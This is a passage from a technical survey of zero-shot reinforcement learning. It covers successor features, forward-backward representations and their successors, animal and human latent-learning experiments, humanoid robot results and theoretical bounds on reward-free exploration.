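for every state and action. With a discount of 0.5, the new policy can fall short of the best old one by at most four times the error. With a discount of 0.99, the factor is 200, so small errors could in theory do a lot of damage over long horizons. The ordinary theorem for a single policy has the same penalty.

This guarantee compares the new policy only with the old ones, which may all be poor at the new task. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy, when the library holds the best policies for tasks with weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

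Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

The term minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task's weights to those of the nearest task the agent has solved, and φₘₐₓ is the largest norm of any feature vector. The theorem formalizes the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one.

The theorem's limit on the agent's loss grows with the distance between the new task and the nearest old one. Suppose the five-state agent has solved the tasks (1, 0) and (0, 1) and has exact predictions. For a new task (0.1, 1), the nearest old task is 0.1 away, so the agent loses at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. It actually loses nothing, because going down is still best. The agent would also act optimally on (0.8, 1), but the theorem gives no reason to expect this, because the limit there is 3.2 and no policy in this world can earn more than 2.

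Di Ventura and colleagues note that the library would have to contain a best policy for every reward to give a guarantee that covers them all. A world with two actions in each of 20 states has over a million deterministic policies. Many would never be needed, but it is hard to know which. The agent also has to search the whole library whenever it acts on a new reward. Later methods instead learn successor measures for many policies at once.

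### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal, picking up or avoiding three kinds of object on the way. Every 20,000 steps a new task began, and the value of each kind of object changed to a random number between −1 and 1. Over 250 tasks, the agent's average return was more than twice that of an agent that reused old policies without successor features. That agent's return was about twice that of one using ordinary Q-learning.

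Some versions of the agent had to learn their own features from the first 20 tasks, so they gave up all the reward from those tasks. They still reached good performance sooner than the version that was given features matching the rewards exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned features were active almost everywhere, whereas the exact ones were active only at objects and the goal. Sparse features seem to make successor features slow to learn, just as sparse rewards do for values.

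The second environment was a simulated arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on four targets, and its performance also improved on the other eight, although it had learned no policies specifically for them. This is good evidence for generalised policy improvement, but weaker evidence that an agent can handle rewards nobody planned for. The designers had chosen the agent's 12 features in advance to be the distances to the 12 targets, including the eight used for testing.

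### When the transitions change too

Successor features assume that only the reward changes. If a corridor is blocked or a robot moves to a slippery floor, the predictions stored for every policy in the library become out of date. Two papers from 2026 relax this assumption in different ways.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat the transitions the way Barreto and colleagues treat the reward. They write each transition probability as a weighted sum of known features, with weights p that describe the current conditions, such as the wind around a drone. In the twin worlds, for example, let p be the chance that "down" leads to D, as in the original world, and 1 − p the chance that it leads to E. The agent stores separate predictions for the two cases and blends them when it learns p. For a reward in D and p = 0.7, "down" at A is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 ×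 0 = 0.7, which is correct.

However, the blend is exact only for the first step. After that, the stored predictions reflect the dynamics under which the agent learned them. If it learned them in the original world, it would value "forward" at the entrance at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but the true value is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Nikulski and colleagues prove a version of Barreto's second theorem with extra terms for this mismatch. The terms disappear when the dynamics are the same, leaving the original kind of guarantee.

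In their grid world, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6% on new combinations of rewards and dynamics. An earlier method, which generalises successor features across policies and rewards but assumes fixed dynamics, reached 86.7%. Restricted versions of their own method give a more informative comparison. Training with varied rewards alone gave 86.8%, and training with varied dynamics alone gave 91.3%, so most of the gain came from seeing different dynamics. The weighted-sum assumption is also strong here. It suits smooth physical changes, such as those in friction or wind, better than a change such as a door being locked, unless the features already include the locked door.

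A new building causes a different problem, because none of its states appear in the old table. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) have the agent predict outcomes instead of which states it will visit. Outcomes are compact observations that matter for reward but don't belong to any particular task. The agent treats two situations as the same if they lead to the same predictions. A robot that can predict whether turning a handle will open a door in front of it can use that prediction at doors it has never seen. They released the manuscript in April 2026 but finished the research in June 2021.

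Merging situations can discard information the agent needs. If the five-state agent merged B and D because both are one step from A, it could no longer tell whether C comes next without remembering what it had just done, so the merged description would no longer be Markov. Vereecken and colleagues prove that merging by predicted outcomes allows optimal transfer between worlds where a plan fixed in advance does as well as a policy that reacts to each state. Even then, the agent can reuse its behaviour only in situations that the two tasks share. To allow more reuse, the researchers attach the predictions to skills, which are reusable sequences of behaviour such as unlocking a door. Their agents learned skills from demonstrations and then learned new tasks considerably faster. This is a more modest aim than acting well at once on any reward, since the agents still had to learn each new task.

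### Rats in mazes without food

Psychologists asked whether animals learn about a place that offers no reward long before anyone wrote down the successor representation. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day, the second never found any, and the third found food only from day 11.

The first group made fewer errors each day, while the third group kept making many until it got food. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook presentation of the data, shows that the third group's errors fell sharply on day 12, after a single day with food. According to *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, these rats caught up with the group that had been fed all along and then became faster than it. Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that the rats had formed a cognitive map of the maze.

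A plain value table can't easily explain such a sudden change. Without food, all its values would be near zero after ten days, and temporal-difference learning would then have to carry the value of the food back through the maze one junction at a time. An agent with a successor representation would need to change only one number, the reward at the end, but so would an agent that plans its route with a world model. The experiment shows that rats store something useful before they know what it is for, but not in what form. *Tell me why* notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, though evidently too small to produce much improvement in the rats that never found food.

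Later experiments varied how the animals explored, which matters more for the successor representation because its predictions depend on past behaviour. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes two. In one, Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time but were taken out from wherever they were in the maze. The first group later learned the route to the food better than the second, which learned it better than rats that hadn't explored.

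In the other experiment, Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had already experienced the platform in its correct place found it quickly. Rats that had experienced it in a wrong place were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but became faster than them after finding the right place. A simple value learner could also be slow at first, because a platform is a reward to a swimming rat and the learner would go back to where it last found one. The early slowness therefore doesn't prove that the rats had a successor representation. Their later advantage is harder to explain with a simple value learner, and suggests that they had learned something about the pool that was useful for a new goal.

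Menezes and colleagues simulated these designs with a neural network that learned successor features. Their agents had 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward at the goal. As in the rats, exploration that ended at the future goal helped more than random exploration, misdirected exploration or none. However, when exploration ended at a particular place, the researchers also had the agent repeatedly replay staying there, to imitate a rat confined in a goal box. This replay increases the predicted time at the goal, so it may account for part of the advantage.

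### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

An experimenter has to change the transitions as well as the rewards to distinguish a successor representation from a world model. Ida Momennejad and colleagues did this with people in 2017, and the logic of their design also applies to the five-state world.

Suppose a person has learned to go right from A because C gives a reward. The experimenter then starts them in B, where they discover that B now leads to E. Someone who plans with a world model will work out that going right from A is no longer worthwhile. Someone with a successor representation will still go right. They have corrected the row for B, but the row for A still contains 0.5 for C because they haven't walked from A since the change. If the transitions had stayed the same and they had discovered that C no longer gives a reward, they would have adjusted at once. In two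 behavioural studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people did adapt better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger, preregistered study based on that task. They recruited 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels, and set the task in a virtual apartment with hidden cash or a virtual bar with drinks as rewards. Each environment had ten states and four paths. Participants first had 24 trials to learn the best path, then nine trials that began partway along, during which they could discover a change. Finally, they chose a path from the start five times, without being told whether they were right.

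Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the estimated odds of adapting were about 1,200 times higher after the reward changed than after the transitions changed. These are odds for an individual participant in a statistical model, so they make the difference look larger than raw percentages would. After the transitions changed, participants were no more likely to switch paths than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. High-risk drinkers showed no sign of relying more on a successor representation than low-risk drinkers did. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely more on model-free habits.

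In another condition, the new reward appeared in a place that participants had rarely visited, like a reward in D for someone who always goes right from A. An ordinary successor representation should fail here because it predicts almost no time in that place. But participants adapted as well as they did to other changed rewards, unlike people tested in 2017, who had found this kind of change harder. Exploration doesn't explain the result, because participants had taken the worst path on only about 1% of the learning trials.

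There are two main explanations. People may plan with a world model but update their beliefs about transitions more slowly than those about rewards, a possibility Momennejad and colleagues had already considered. Or they may have a successor representation for a policy that chooses at random, which they could have learned from the first four trials, when every participant went down each path once. Musial and colleagues favour a simplified version of the second explanation, which tracks only a few important places and is combined with some model-free learning. It fitted the choices somewhat better, and people responded faster after changed transitions than after changed rewards, which is odd if they were planning. But Musial and colleagues added these models after seeing the results, and they say they can't clearly decide between the two explanations from the data.

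Predicting from random behaviour prepares an agent for many rewards with little computation. For an agent that tosses a coin at A, the row for A is 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0, with some time in both C and D. If the reward is in D and the side room gives 0.1 per step, this agent values "forward" at the entrance at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and "aside" at 0.1, so it correctly goes forward. But if the side room gives 0.3 per step, "aside" is worth 0.3 and the agent takes it, even though it could get 0.5 by going forward and then down. It undervalues "forward" because its predictions include a wrong turn at A that it would never actually make.

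## Can one representation serve every reward?

A library of successor features works well only for rewards that suit one of the stored policies. To handle any reward, an agent needs predictions for whichever policy is best for that reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce such an agent. The agent trains without knowing the final reward and must act well as soon as it receives it, with no further training or planning.

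Serving every reward would be easy with unlimited computing resources. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that one could list every reward function up to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. In the five-state world, if the reward in each state can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the list has 11⁵ = 161,051 entries. But for every entry, the best policy is either "always right" or "always down". A practical method has to exploit this kind of overlap in worlds where nobody could work it out by hand.

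### Direct and compositional methods

Di Ventura and colleagues sort zero-shot methods into direct and compositional ones. A direct method feeds the reward into the value function, which returns the optimal values for that reward, Q*(s, a, r). A compositional method stores another prediction, such as successor features, and combines it with the reward to get the values.

Goal-conditioned value functions are direct methods for a narrow family of rewards. To handle a wider range of rewards, a direct method has to encode each reward function as a short list of numbers, z, that a network can take as input.

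Hilbert representations, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, use a network φ to place each state in an abstract space where the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are. Each direction z in this space defines a reward for moving that way, r_z(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, and the agent learns a policy for every direction. Given a reward, the agent picks the direction whose r_z fits it best by least squares. Unlike a quasimetric, this distance is the same both ways, so it can't represent one-way routes. And because r_z is 0 when the agent stays where it is, it can't match a reward of 1 for each step spent in C.

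Functional reward encoding, which Frans and colleagues introduced the same year, learns z from examples. One network compresses a set of states and their rewards into z, and another reconstructs rewards from z. The training rewards are a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear functions of the state, and the outputs of random neural networks. The agent then learns Q(s, a, z) by ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards from this mixture. It can accept rewards for things other than reaching a goal, but there is no particular reason to expect it to do well on a reward unlike any in the mixture.

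Di Ventura and colleagues trace the shortfall of a zero-shot policy to three sources. If Q* is the best possible value function for the new reward and Q^π is the value function of the policy the agent comes up with, then roughly

‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ C₁ × inference error + C₂ × reward error + C₃ × approximation error

where the left-hand side is the largest gap over all states and actions, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. Inference error arises when the agent can't carry out the combining step exactly, for example because its library lacks the best policy for the new reward. Reward error arises when z describes a somewhat different reward from the one supplied. The agent whose only features were "in C" and "in D" made this error when it treated a reward in E as no reward at all. Approximation error is whatever the networks failed to learn accurately.

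Successor features with a library of policies can have all three errors. Universal successor features replace the library with one network, which takes the reward weights as an input and predicts the future under the best policy for those weights. They have no inference error, because there is no library to search, but the network has more to learn. Direct methods also have no inference error, but they can give different rewards the same z, and a single value function can't be right for all of those rewards.

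Di Ventura and colleagues calculated these errors exactly for three compositional methods in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. Methods with less of one kind of error mostly had more of another, and their total errors were similar. Adding features removed the reward error from both kinds of successor features but raised the approximation error of the methods that must generalise across rewards.

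### The forward-backward method

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations, or FB, in 2021. FB is a compositional method that doesn't require hand-chosen features. It learns the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to worlds with too many states to list. For a given state, first action and policy, the successor measure gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend in any region of the world.

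FB approximates this measure as a product:

M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺)

Here s⁺ is a possible future state, and ρ(s⁺) is how often it occurs in the training data. The vector z has d numbers and stands for a task, and π_z is the agent's policy for that task. The forward network F summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in s and then follows π_z. The backward network B summarises s⁺ as a destination. Each network outputs d numbers, and the dot product of the two outputs, scaled by ρ, is the predicted time.

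Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a transition (s, a, s′) and an unrelated state s⁺ from the data, and draw a task vector z.
2. Find the action a′ that π_z would take in s′, which is the one with the highest F(s′, a′, z)·z.
3. Adjust F and B to reduce the loss.

The loss is

L(F, B) = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s)]

where the bars mark slowly changing copies of the networks that this step leaves alone. In words, the time the agent will spend in s⁺ starting from s should be γ times the time it will spend there starting from s′, plus 1 if it is in s⁺ already. The squared term enforces the first part. The last term supplies the 1, by raising the prediction for the state the agent is in. (Touati and colleagues start counting one step later, so their last term has B(s′) instead.) No reward from the environment appears in the loss.

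When somebody supplies a reward r, the agent multiplies the reward in each state by B for that state and averages over the data:

z_r = E[r(s) B(s)]

It then takes whichever action maximises F(s, a, z_r)·z_r.

To see why this works, suppose the product matches the successor measure exactly. The value of an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over all states. If you replace the time with the product, F factors out of the sum and leaves z_r. So F(s, a, z)·z_r is the value of the action for the reward r under the policy π_z, for any z. When z = z_r, π_z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, which is the best action according to its own values. It therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal.

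In the five-state world, suppose the data contain each state equally often, and let B(s) be a list of five numbers with a 1 in the position for s and 0s elsewhere. F is then the matching row of predicted times multiplied by 5. For a reward in D, z_r is (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). At A, F for "down" is (5, 0, 0, 5, 0), so "down" is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1. F for "right" is (5, 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0), so "right" is worth 0, and the agent goes down.

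The entrance in front of A shows why F needs z as an input. If the reward is 1 in D and 0.3 in the side room, the agent that predicted from random behaviour wrongly chooses the side room. With FB, the prediction for "forward" depends on the task, and for this task it includes going down at A. Going forward is therefore worth 0.5, more than the 0.3 for entering the side room.

The same networks also accept other kinds of instruction. To reach a state g, the agent sets z = B(g). To imitate a recorded movement, it sets z to the average of B over the states in the recording.

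In a 2023 paper, Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks, including reaching places in a maze and making simulated bodies walk, run, flip or jump. The agents learned from recordings of exploration without rewards, then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards or, in the maze, just the goal. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard algorithm on the same recordings with the rewards included. FB reached 81% of the standard algorithm's score on average, and 85% on one of the three sets of recordings. The best version of successor features reached 74%, and many of the others did well on some tasks and badly on others. FB's vectors had only 50 numbers, or 100 in the maze. All the test worlds were deterministic.

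### A policy that depends on its own predictions

FB's training is circular because F predicts which states π_z will visit, and π_z chooses its actions using F. Every change to F therefore also changes what F should predict.

Q-learning is circular too, but with a table, each full round of updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, which guarantees convergence. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that FB's updates lack this property. For example, if the reward is 2 in C and 1 in D, both actions at A are worth 1, and a tiny error in F can switch the policy from one to the other. The switch doesn't change the value at A, so Q-learning is unaffected. But the predicted time in D for an agent going forward from the entrance jumps from 0.5 to 0.

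This shows only that the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply to FB, which might still converge. Zheng and colleagues also trained FB in a world with three states, where the agent chooses once between staying put and moving to one of two dead ends. After 100,000 training steps, FB's predictions and policy still had small but measurable errors, even though this world is about as easy to learn as any.

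### Why an exact representation has to be so large

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so even perfect training can't make a smaller one exact.

In the five-state world, with rewards that depend only on the state, the successor representation M of a fixed policy is a five-by-five table. FB represents M as the product of a table with d columns and a table with d rows, and such a product has at most d linearly independent columns. The Bellman equation gives the reward from the values V, as r = V − γPV, so two different rewards can never have the same values in every state. This means that all five columns of M are independent, and d must be at least 5 to represent M exactly. If the reward can also depend on the action, M needs a row and a column for every state-action pair. With two actions in each state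 there are 10 pairs, so d must be at least 10. A world with continuous positions has infinitely many pairs, so no network can represent M exactly, however large it is.

With fewer dimensions, the step that computes z_r compresses five numbers into four or fewer, so some different rewards get the same z. Suppose training has made B(C) and B(D) equal. The same reward in C or in D then gives the same z, so the agent does the same thing in both cases, although it should go right for one and down for the other. A reward of 1 in C and −1 in D gives z = 0, so the predicted value of every action is 0, while the true values are 0.5 for "right" and −1 for "down". Multiplying this reward by 1,000 changes the true values to 500 and −1,000, but the predictions stay at 0. The errors can therefore be arbitrarily large for some rewards, and no amount of training can remove them.

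The result is less damaging than it sounds, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 doesn't change the best behaviour. The harm in the example is that the agent can't tell "right" from "down". The proof also shows only that such rewards exist, and people may rarely want them. Touati and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2023 that with finitely many dimensions, FB's policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the components of B. In this respect FB is no more general than successor features. Its advantage is that it finds its own features, so it can have more of them without anyone designing them.

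A few well-chosen features can be enough to choose the right actions for many goals. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n states, where the agent can move one step left or right. Representing the position by its sine and cosine takes only two numbers. These features turn the reward for reaching a goal into a smooth wave that peaks at the goal. The predicted values are wrong because this isn't the reward the designer supplied, but an agent that moves toward the peak still takes the shortest path to any of the n goals.

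They also explain why long-run predictions are easier to compress than single steps. One step on the ring barely changes the agent's position, so a model of single steps has to keep nearly every detail. After many random steps, small differences in the starting point have little effect on where the agent ends up. Long-run predictions can be broken down into waves around the ring, from broad to narrow, and when the discount is close to 1, the tenth wave matters only about a hundredth as much as the first. A compressed representation therefore tends to keep the broad layout of a reward and lose fine detail, such as a penalty for one small spot on the floor, which is a concern for safety constraints.

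### One step of improvement

Zheng and colleagues remove the circularity with a simpler method, one-step FB. It learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the recordings. The loss is the same, except that F no longer takes z as an input and the next action a′ comes from the recordings. A separate network then learns to choose actions that maximise F(s, a)·z for many z. In the three-state world, the errors fell below one part in a million within 40,000 steps, although one-step FB also had an easier learning task.

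The results on larger tasks were as follows. The first four rows are average returns, and the rest are percentages of successful attempts.

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 |
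| Handling several objects | 6 | 8 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 |
| Handling several objects, from images | 13 | 16 |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance. One-step FB scored on average 1.4 times as much as ordinary FB when compared row by row, or about 1.2 times as much without the four-legged robot and the arm. Both methods failed at most of the object-handling tasks.

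One-step FB gains stability but is no longer meant to find the best policy. It improves on the recorded behaviour only once, so its predictions can include mistakes that the improved policy would no longer make, like those of the agent that predicted from random behaviour. Zheng and colleagues accept that its policies may be suboptimal when reaching the best one takes several rounds of improvement. The size limit also still applies, because the successor measure of a single policy already has as many independent columns as there are state-action pairs.

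Surprisingly, giving up so much usually helped. The most likely explanation is that ordinary FB's theoretical advantage matters little if training doesn't get close to the solution the theory describes.

### TD-JEPA and other repairs

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, kept separate predictions for many policies but changed what the agent predicts. One network, φ, encodes the current state, and another, ψ, encodes future states as features for describing tasks. A predictor T learns the discounted sum of future features under each policy π_z, by reducing

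‖T(φ(s), a, z) − ψ(s′) − γT(φ(s′), a′, z)‖²

This is the temporal-difference rule for successor features, except that the features are learned at the same time. A similar loss with φ and ψ swapped trains ψ. The agent finds z by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the features in ψ, then chooses the action with the highest T·z. The two encoders can keep different information. For example, a robot in a building needs its joint angles to control its legs, but its tasks may depend only on which room it is in.

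Bagatella and colleagues tested TD-JEPA on 65 tasks, with the state given either as direct measurements or as images. The movement tasks are scored out of 1,000, and the others by success rate.

| Tasks | FB | Hilbert representations | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, from measurements | 648 | 620 | 661 |
| Movement, from images | 456 | 391 | 629 |
| Navigation and object handling, from measurements | 39% | 38% | 38% |
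| Navigation and object handling, from images | 40% | 33% | 41% |

TD-JEPA's clear advantage is in movement tasks with images, where the state encoder must do the most processing. Results for individual tasks also vary widely around the averages. From images, TD-JEPA succeeded 97% of the time in a medium-sized maze but 3% of the time when it had to handle two cubes. Its main theoretical guarantees assume that a step from one state to another is as likely as the step back, which isn't true of a robot that falls over more easily than it gets up.

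Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. On the two-legged walker, FB scored 812 in Bagatella's tests but 400 in those of Zheng and colleagues, who reimplemented every method from scratch because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. TD-JEPA scored 785 in Bagatella's tests and 316 in Zheng's. Differences in implementation and training can evidently affect scores more than the choice of method does, so a lead of a few percent in one paper is weak evidence that a method is better.

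In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) kept FB and tried to fix its training. They examined the successor measures that FB had learned for the walker. A successor measure is an amount of time, so it can't be negative, but many of the learned values were, and some were far too large. Part of the cause is that π_z can choose actions that never occur in the recordings, and the network's unchecked estimates for those actions then become training targets. Their method, BREEZE, bases these targets on recorded actions and uses networks that can represent more complicated behaviour. Enlarging FB's original networks hadn't helped. BREEZE's values mostly stayed within a plausible range, and its scores were the best or close to the best on two benchmarks.

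### Humanoids

The most ambitious tests of FB use human-shaped bodies, which fall over under almost any random behaviour, so unguided exploration produces few useful recordings. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* by adding about 29 hours of human motion capture.

The model Meta Motivo controls a simulated body with 69 control signals. It learns F and B from its own experience, while a separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its movements from recorded human ones. The policy maximises F·z plus a bonus for movements that look human. During training, some task vectors come from the motion recordings, some from states the agent has reached, and some are random directions.

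The researchers then tested Meta Motivo on 45 rewards, 50 poses to reach and 990 new movements to copy. For comparison, they trained separate agents for each reward, pose or movement. Meta Motivo earned on average 61% as much reward as these specialists. It reached 48% of the poses, against 98% for the specialists, and copied 83% of the new movements, against 94%. Averaged over all the measures, it achieved 73.4% of the specialists' performance. A larger version with 288 million parameters earned 72% as much reward as the specialists and reached 66% of the poses.

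Meta Motivo's reward scores understate how useful its behaviour was. Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and the specialists, and judged that they carried out the reward-based tasks about equally often. They rated Meta Motivo as more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists in 4%. A planner that used the true simulator earned 18% more reward than Meta Motivo, but it took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement, while Meta Motivo took 12 seconds.

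Meta Motivo does badly on tasks unlike the motion recordings it was trained on, such as moving around on the ground. Its input describes only its own body, so it can't find its way through a building or handle objects. "Every reward" here therefore means only every reward for moving the body.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. They trained the policy in simulation and varied masses, friction and sensor noise so that it wouldn't rely on the simulator's details. Because the real robot can't observe its full state, the policy also uses a history of recent observations and actions. During training, they also applied fixed penalties for unsafe behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit.

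On the real robot, a single model followed dances and walking styles, moved into requested poses, and recovered from kicks and shoves. It also responded to new rewards for moving at a given speed, crouching or raising its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms up. These were demonstrations on selected tasks. The scores all come from simulation, where the deployable version earned 26% less reward than an idealised version that could observe everything and trained without random variations. For tracking movements, the gap was only 2.5%.

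Computing z_r from the reward was a weak point, because the robot uses a random sample of stored states and the same reward can therefore produce different behaviour each time. For one of the two rewards that Li and colleagues examined closely, a few repetitions scored very poorly.

People can also adjust the vector z when the first one doesn't work well enough. With an extra 4 kg strapped to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. Li and colleagues searched for a better z by trial and error, leaving the networks unchanged, and the robot then stood for more than 15 seconds. With this search the method is no longer zero-shot, but searching takes much less computation than retraining.

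### Are these methods goal-agnostic?

FB is trained before the final reward is known, but its training still involves rewards. Each z it samples represents a reward that π_z learns to maximise. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call FB "pseudo reward-free", along with universal successor features, TD-JEPA, Hilbert representations and functional reward encoding. They use "reward-free" only for methods whose stored predictions don't depend on maximising anything, such as the successor representation of a fixed policy.

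Someone still has to choose how to draw the training rewards. In their 2023 tests, Touati and colleagues drew half of FB's task vectors at random and based the other half on reaching recorded states. Meta Motivo's mixture favours human movements, and BFM-Zero applies safety penalties to every task it learns. Each choice is a sensible guess about what people will want. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that FB and universal successor features become less accurate on rewards far from the ones they trained on, because the networks have to generalise further. Such methods are agnostic about which goal will come up, but they depend on assumptions about the range of likely goals.

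This dependence is hard to avoid without giving up something else. An agent that has learned without rewards has no policies matched to particular rewards, so it must search when a reward arrives to be sure of finding the best policy. The 2025 method of proto successor measures does this by solving an optimisation problem over the possible successor measures. One-step FB learns its predictions without rewards and needs no search, but it can't guarantee the best policy. FB also needs no search, and its policies are optimal in theory, but it has to train on rewards first.

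Training data can also favor some tasks over others, even when an agent learns without rewards. In the 2023 tests, one of the three datasets covered the four-legged robot's movements so poorly that even the standard algorithm, trained with the correct rewards, did badly on all four of the robot's tasks.

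## Is preparing for every reward worth the cost?

The four-legged robot's results show that a learning method can't make up for missing experience. An agent that must be ready for any reward has to explore everything a reward might depend on, while an agent with one known task can concentrate on what matters for that task. Theorists have worked out how much more experience an agent needs to be ready for any reward.

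### The cost in experience

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and sees states but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from its records without acting again. Rewards can take any value between 0 and 1 per step and are not discounted. The agent succeeds if its policy comes within ε of the best expected return for every such reward function, including one that an adversary designed after studying the agent's records.

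Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, pretend that being there at that moment pays 1 and everything else pays nothing. Use a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Collect data by running policies drawn at random from this collection.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When a reward arrives, plan with the estimated transitions.

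Some states are almost impossible to reach. In one of the paper's examples, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million attempts. The algorithm can neglect such states, because a reward there would hardly change the expected return. In the five-state world, it would neglect state E.

For S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every reward when ε is small, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². Learning for one known reward takes only about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every reward multiplies the minimum by the number of states.

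To see where this factor comes from, suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 100,000 times. If a reward of 1 was assigned to half of the states before the agent's first try, the agent needs to estimate only the total probability of landing in that half. That estimate is typically off by about 0.0013, because the errors for individual states mostly cancel out. But an adversary who sees the results first can put the reward in the states whose probability the agent has overestimated. The errors then add up to about 0.04, 32 times as much. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so getting back to 0.0013 would take about 1,000 times as many tries.

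The proof of the lower bound uses a world where this happens in many places at once. The agent moves down a branching tree to one of n states, and each action there leads to one of 2n final states with nearly equal probability. One part of the reward can force the agent into any of the n states, and another part can favour any selection of final states. The agent therefore needs accurate estimates of all 2n probabilities for every action in each of the n states.

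Jin and colleagues left open whether the extra factor of S is necessary when someone has fixed the reward in advance but not revealed it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it isn't. Their agent first estimates how often different policies would visit each state and action. It then explores with a mixture of policies that covers everything any policy would visit often. If ε is small enough, H³SA/ε² episodes prepare the agent for a whole list of hidden rewards, and no algorithm can do better even for a single reward it knows from the start. (The third H is there because they let the transition probabilities change from step to step.)

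With a longer list of rewards, the agent needs a smaller chance of failure on each one, but the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Li and colleagues call preparing for such a list "reward-agnostic" exploration. They call the harder task of preparing for every reward "reward-free" exploration, and their algorithm needs H³S²A/ε² episodes for it.

The table applies these formulas to a world with 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, with ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

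| Rewards to prepare for | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | 400 million |
| A fixed list, hidden during exploration | H³SA/ε² | 400 million |
| Every reward, method of Li and colleagues | H³S²A/ε² | 400 billion |
| Every reward, method of Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² | 40 trillion |
| Every reward, minimum proved by Jin and colleagues | H²S²A/ε² | 40 billion |

The ratios in this table are more meaningful than the totals, because the omitted "smaller terms" are smaller only when ε is tiny. In this example, Li and colleagues' guarantee takes the simple form in the table only after about H¹¹S⁷A⁷ episodes, or 10³⁶. The full bound from Jin and colleagues has a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, which at ε = 0.1 is ten million times larger than the term shown. But the factor of S between preparing for a fixed list of rewards and preparing for every reward is real. *Improved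 Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) notes that the two settings differ by this factor even though they may look only mildly different.

An agent needs only a little more exploration when it doesn't know the reward in advance. It needs much more to guarantee good results on a reward that exploits its own errors. The smaller amount is enough if the designer writes the reward without looking at the agent's data. If the designer watches the agent and repeatedly adjusts the reward, the guarantee for that amount doesn't strictly apply, because each new reward depends on what the agent learned. But this designer isn't trying to find the agent's errors, so the exploration needed is probably much closer to the smaller amount than to the larger one.

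### When every reward is no harder than one

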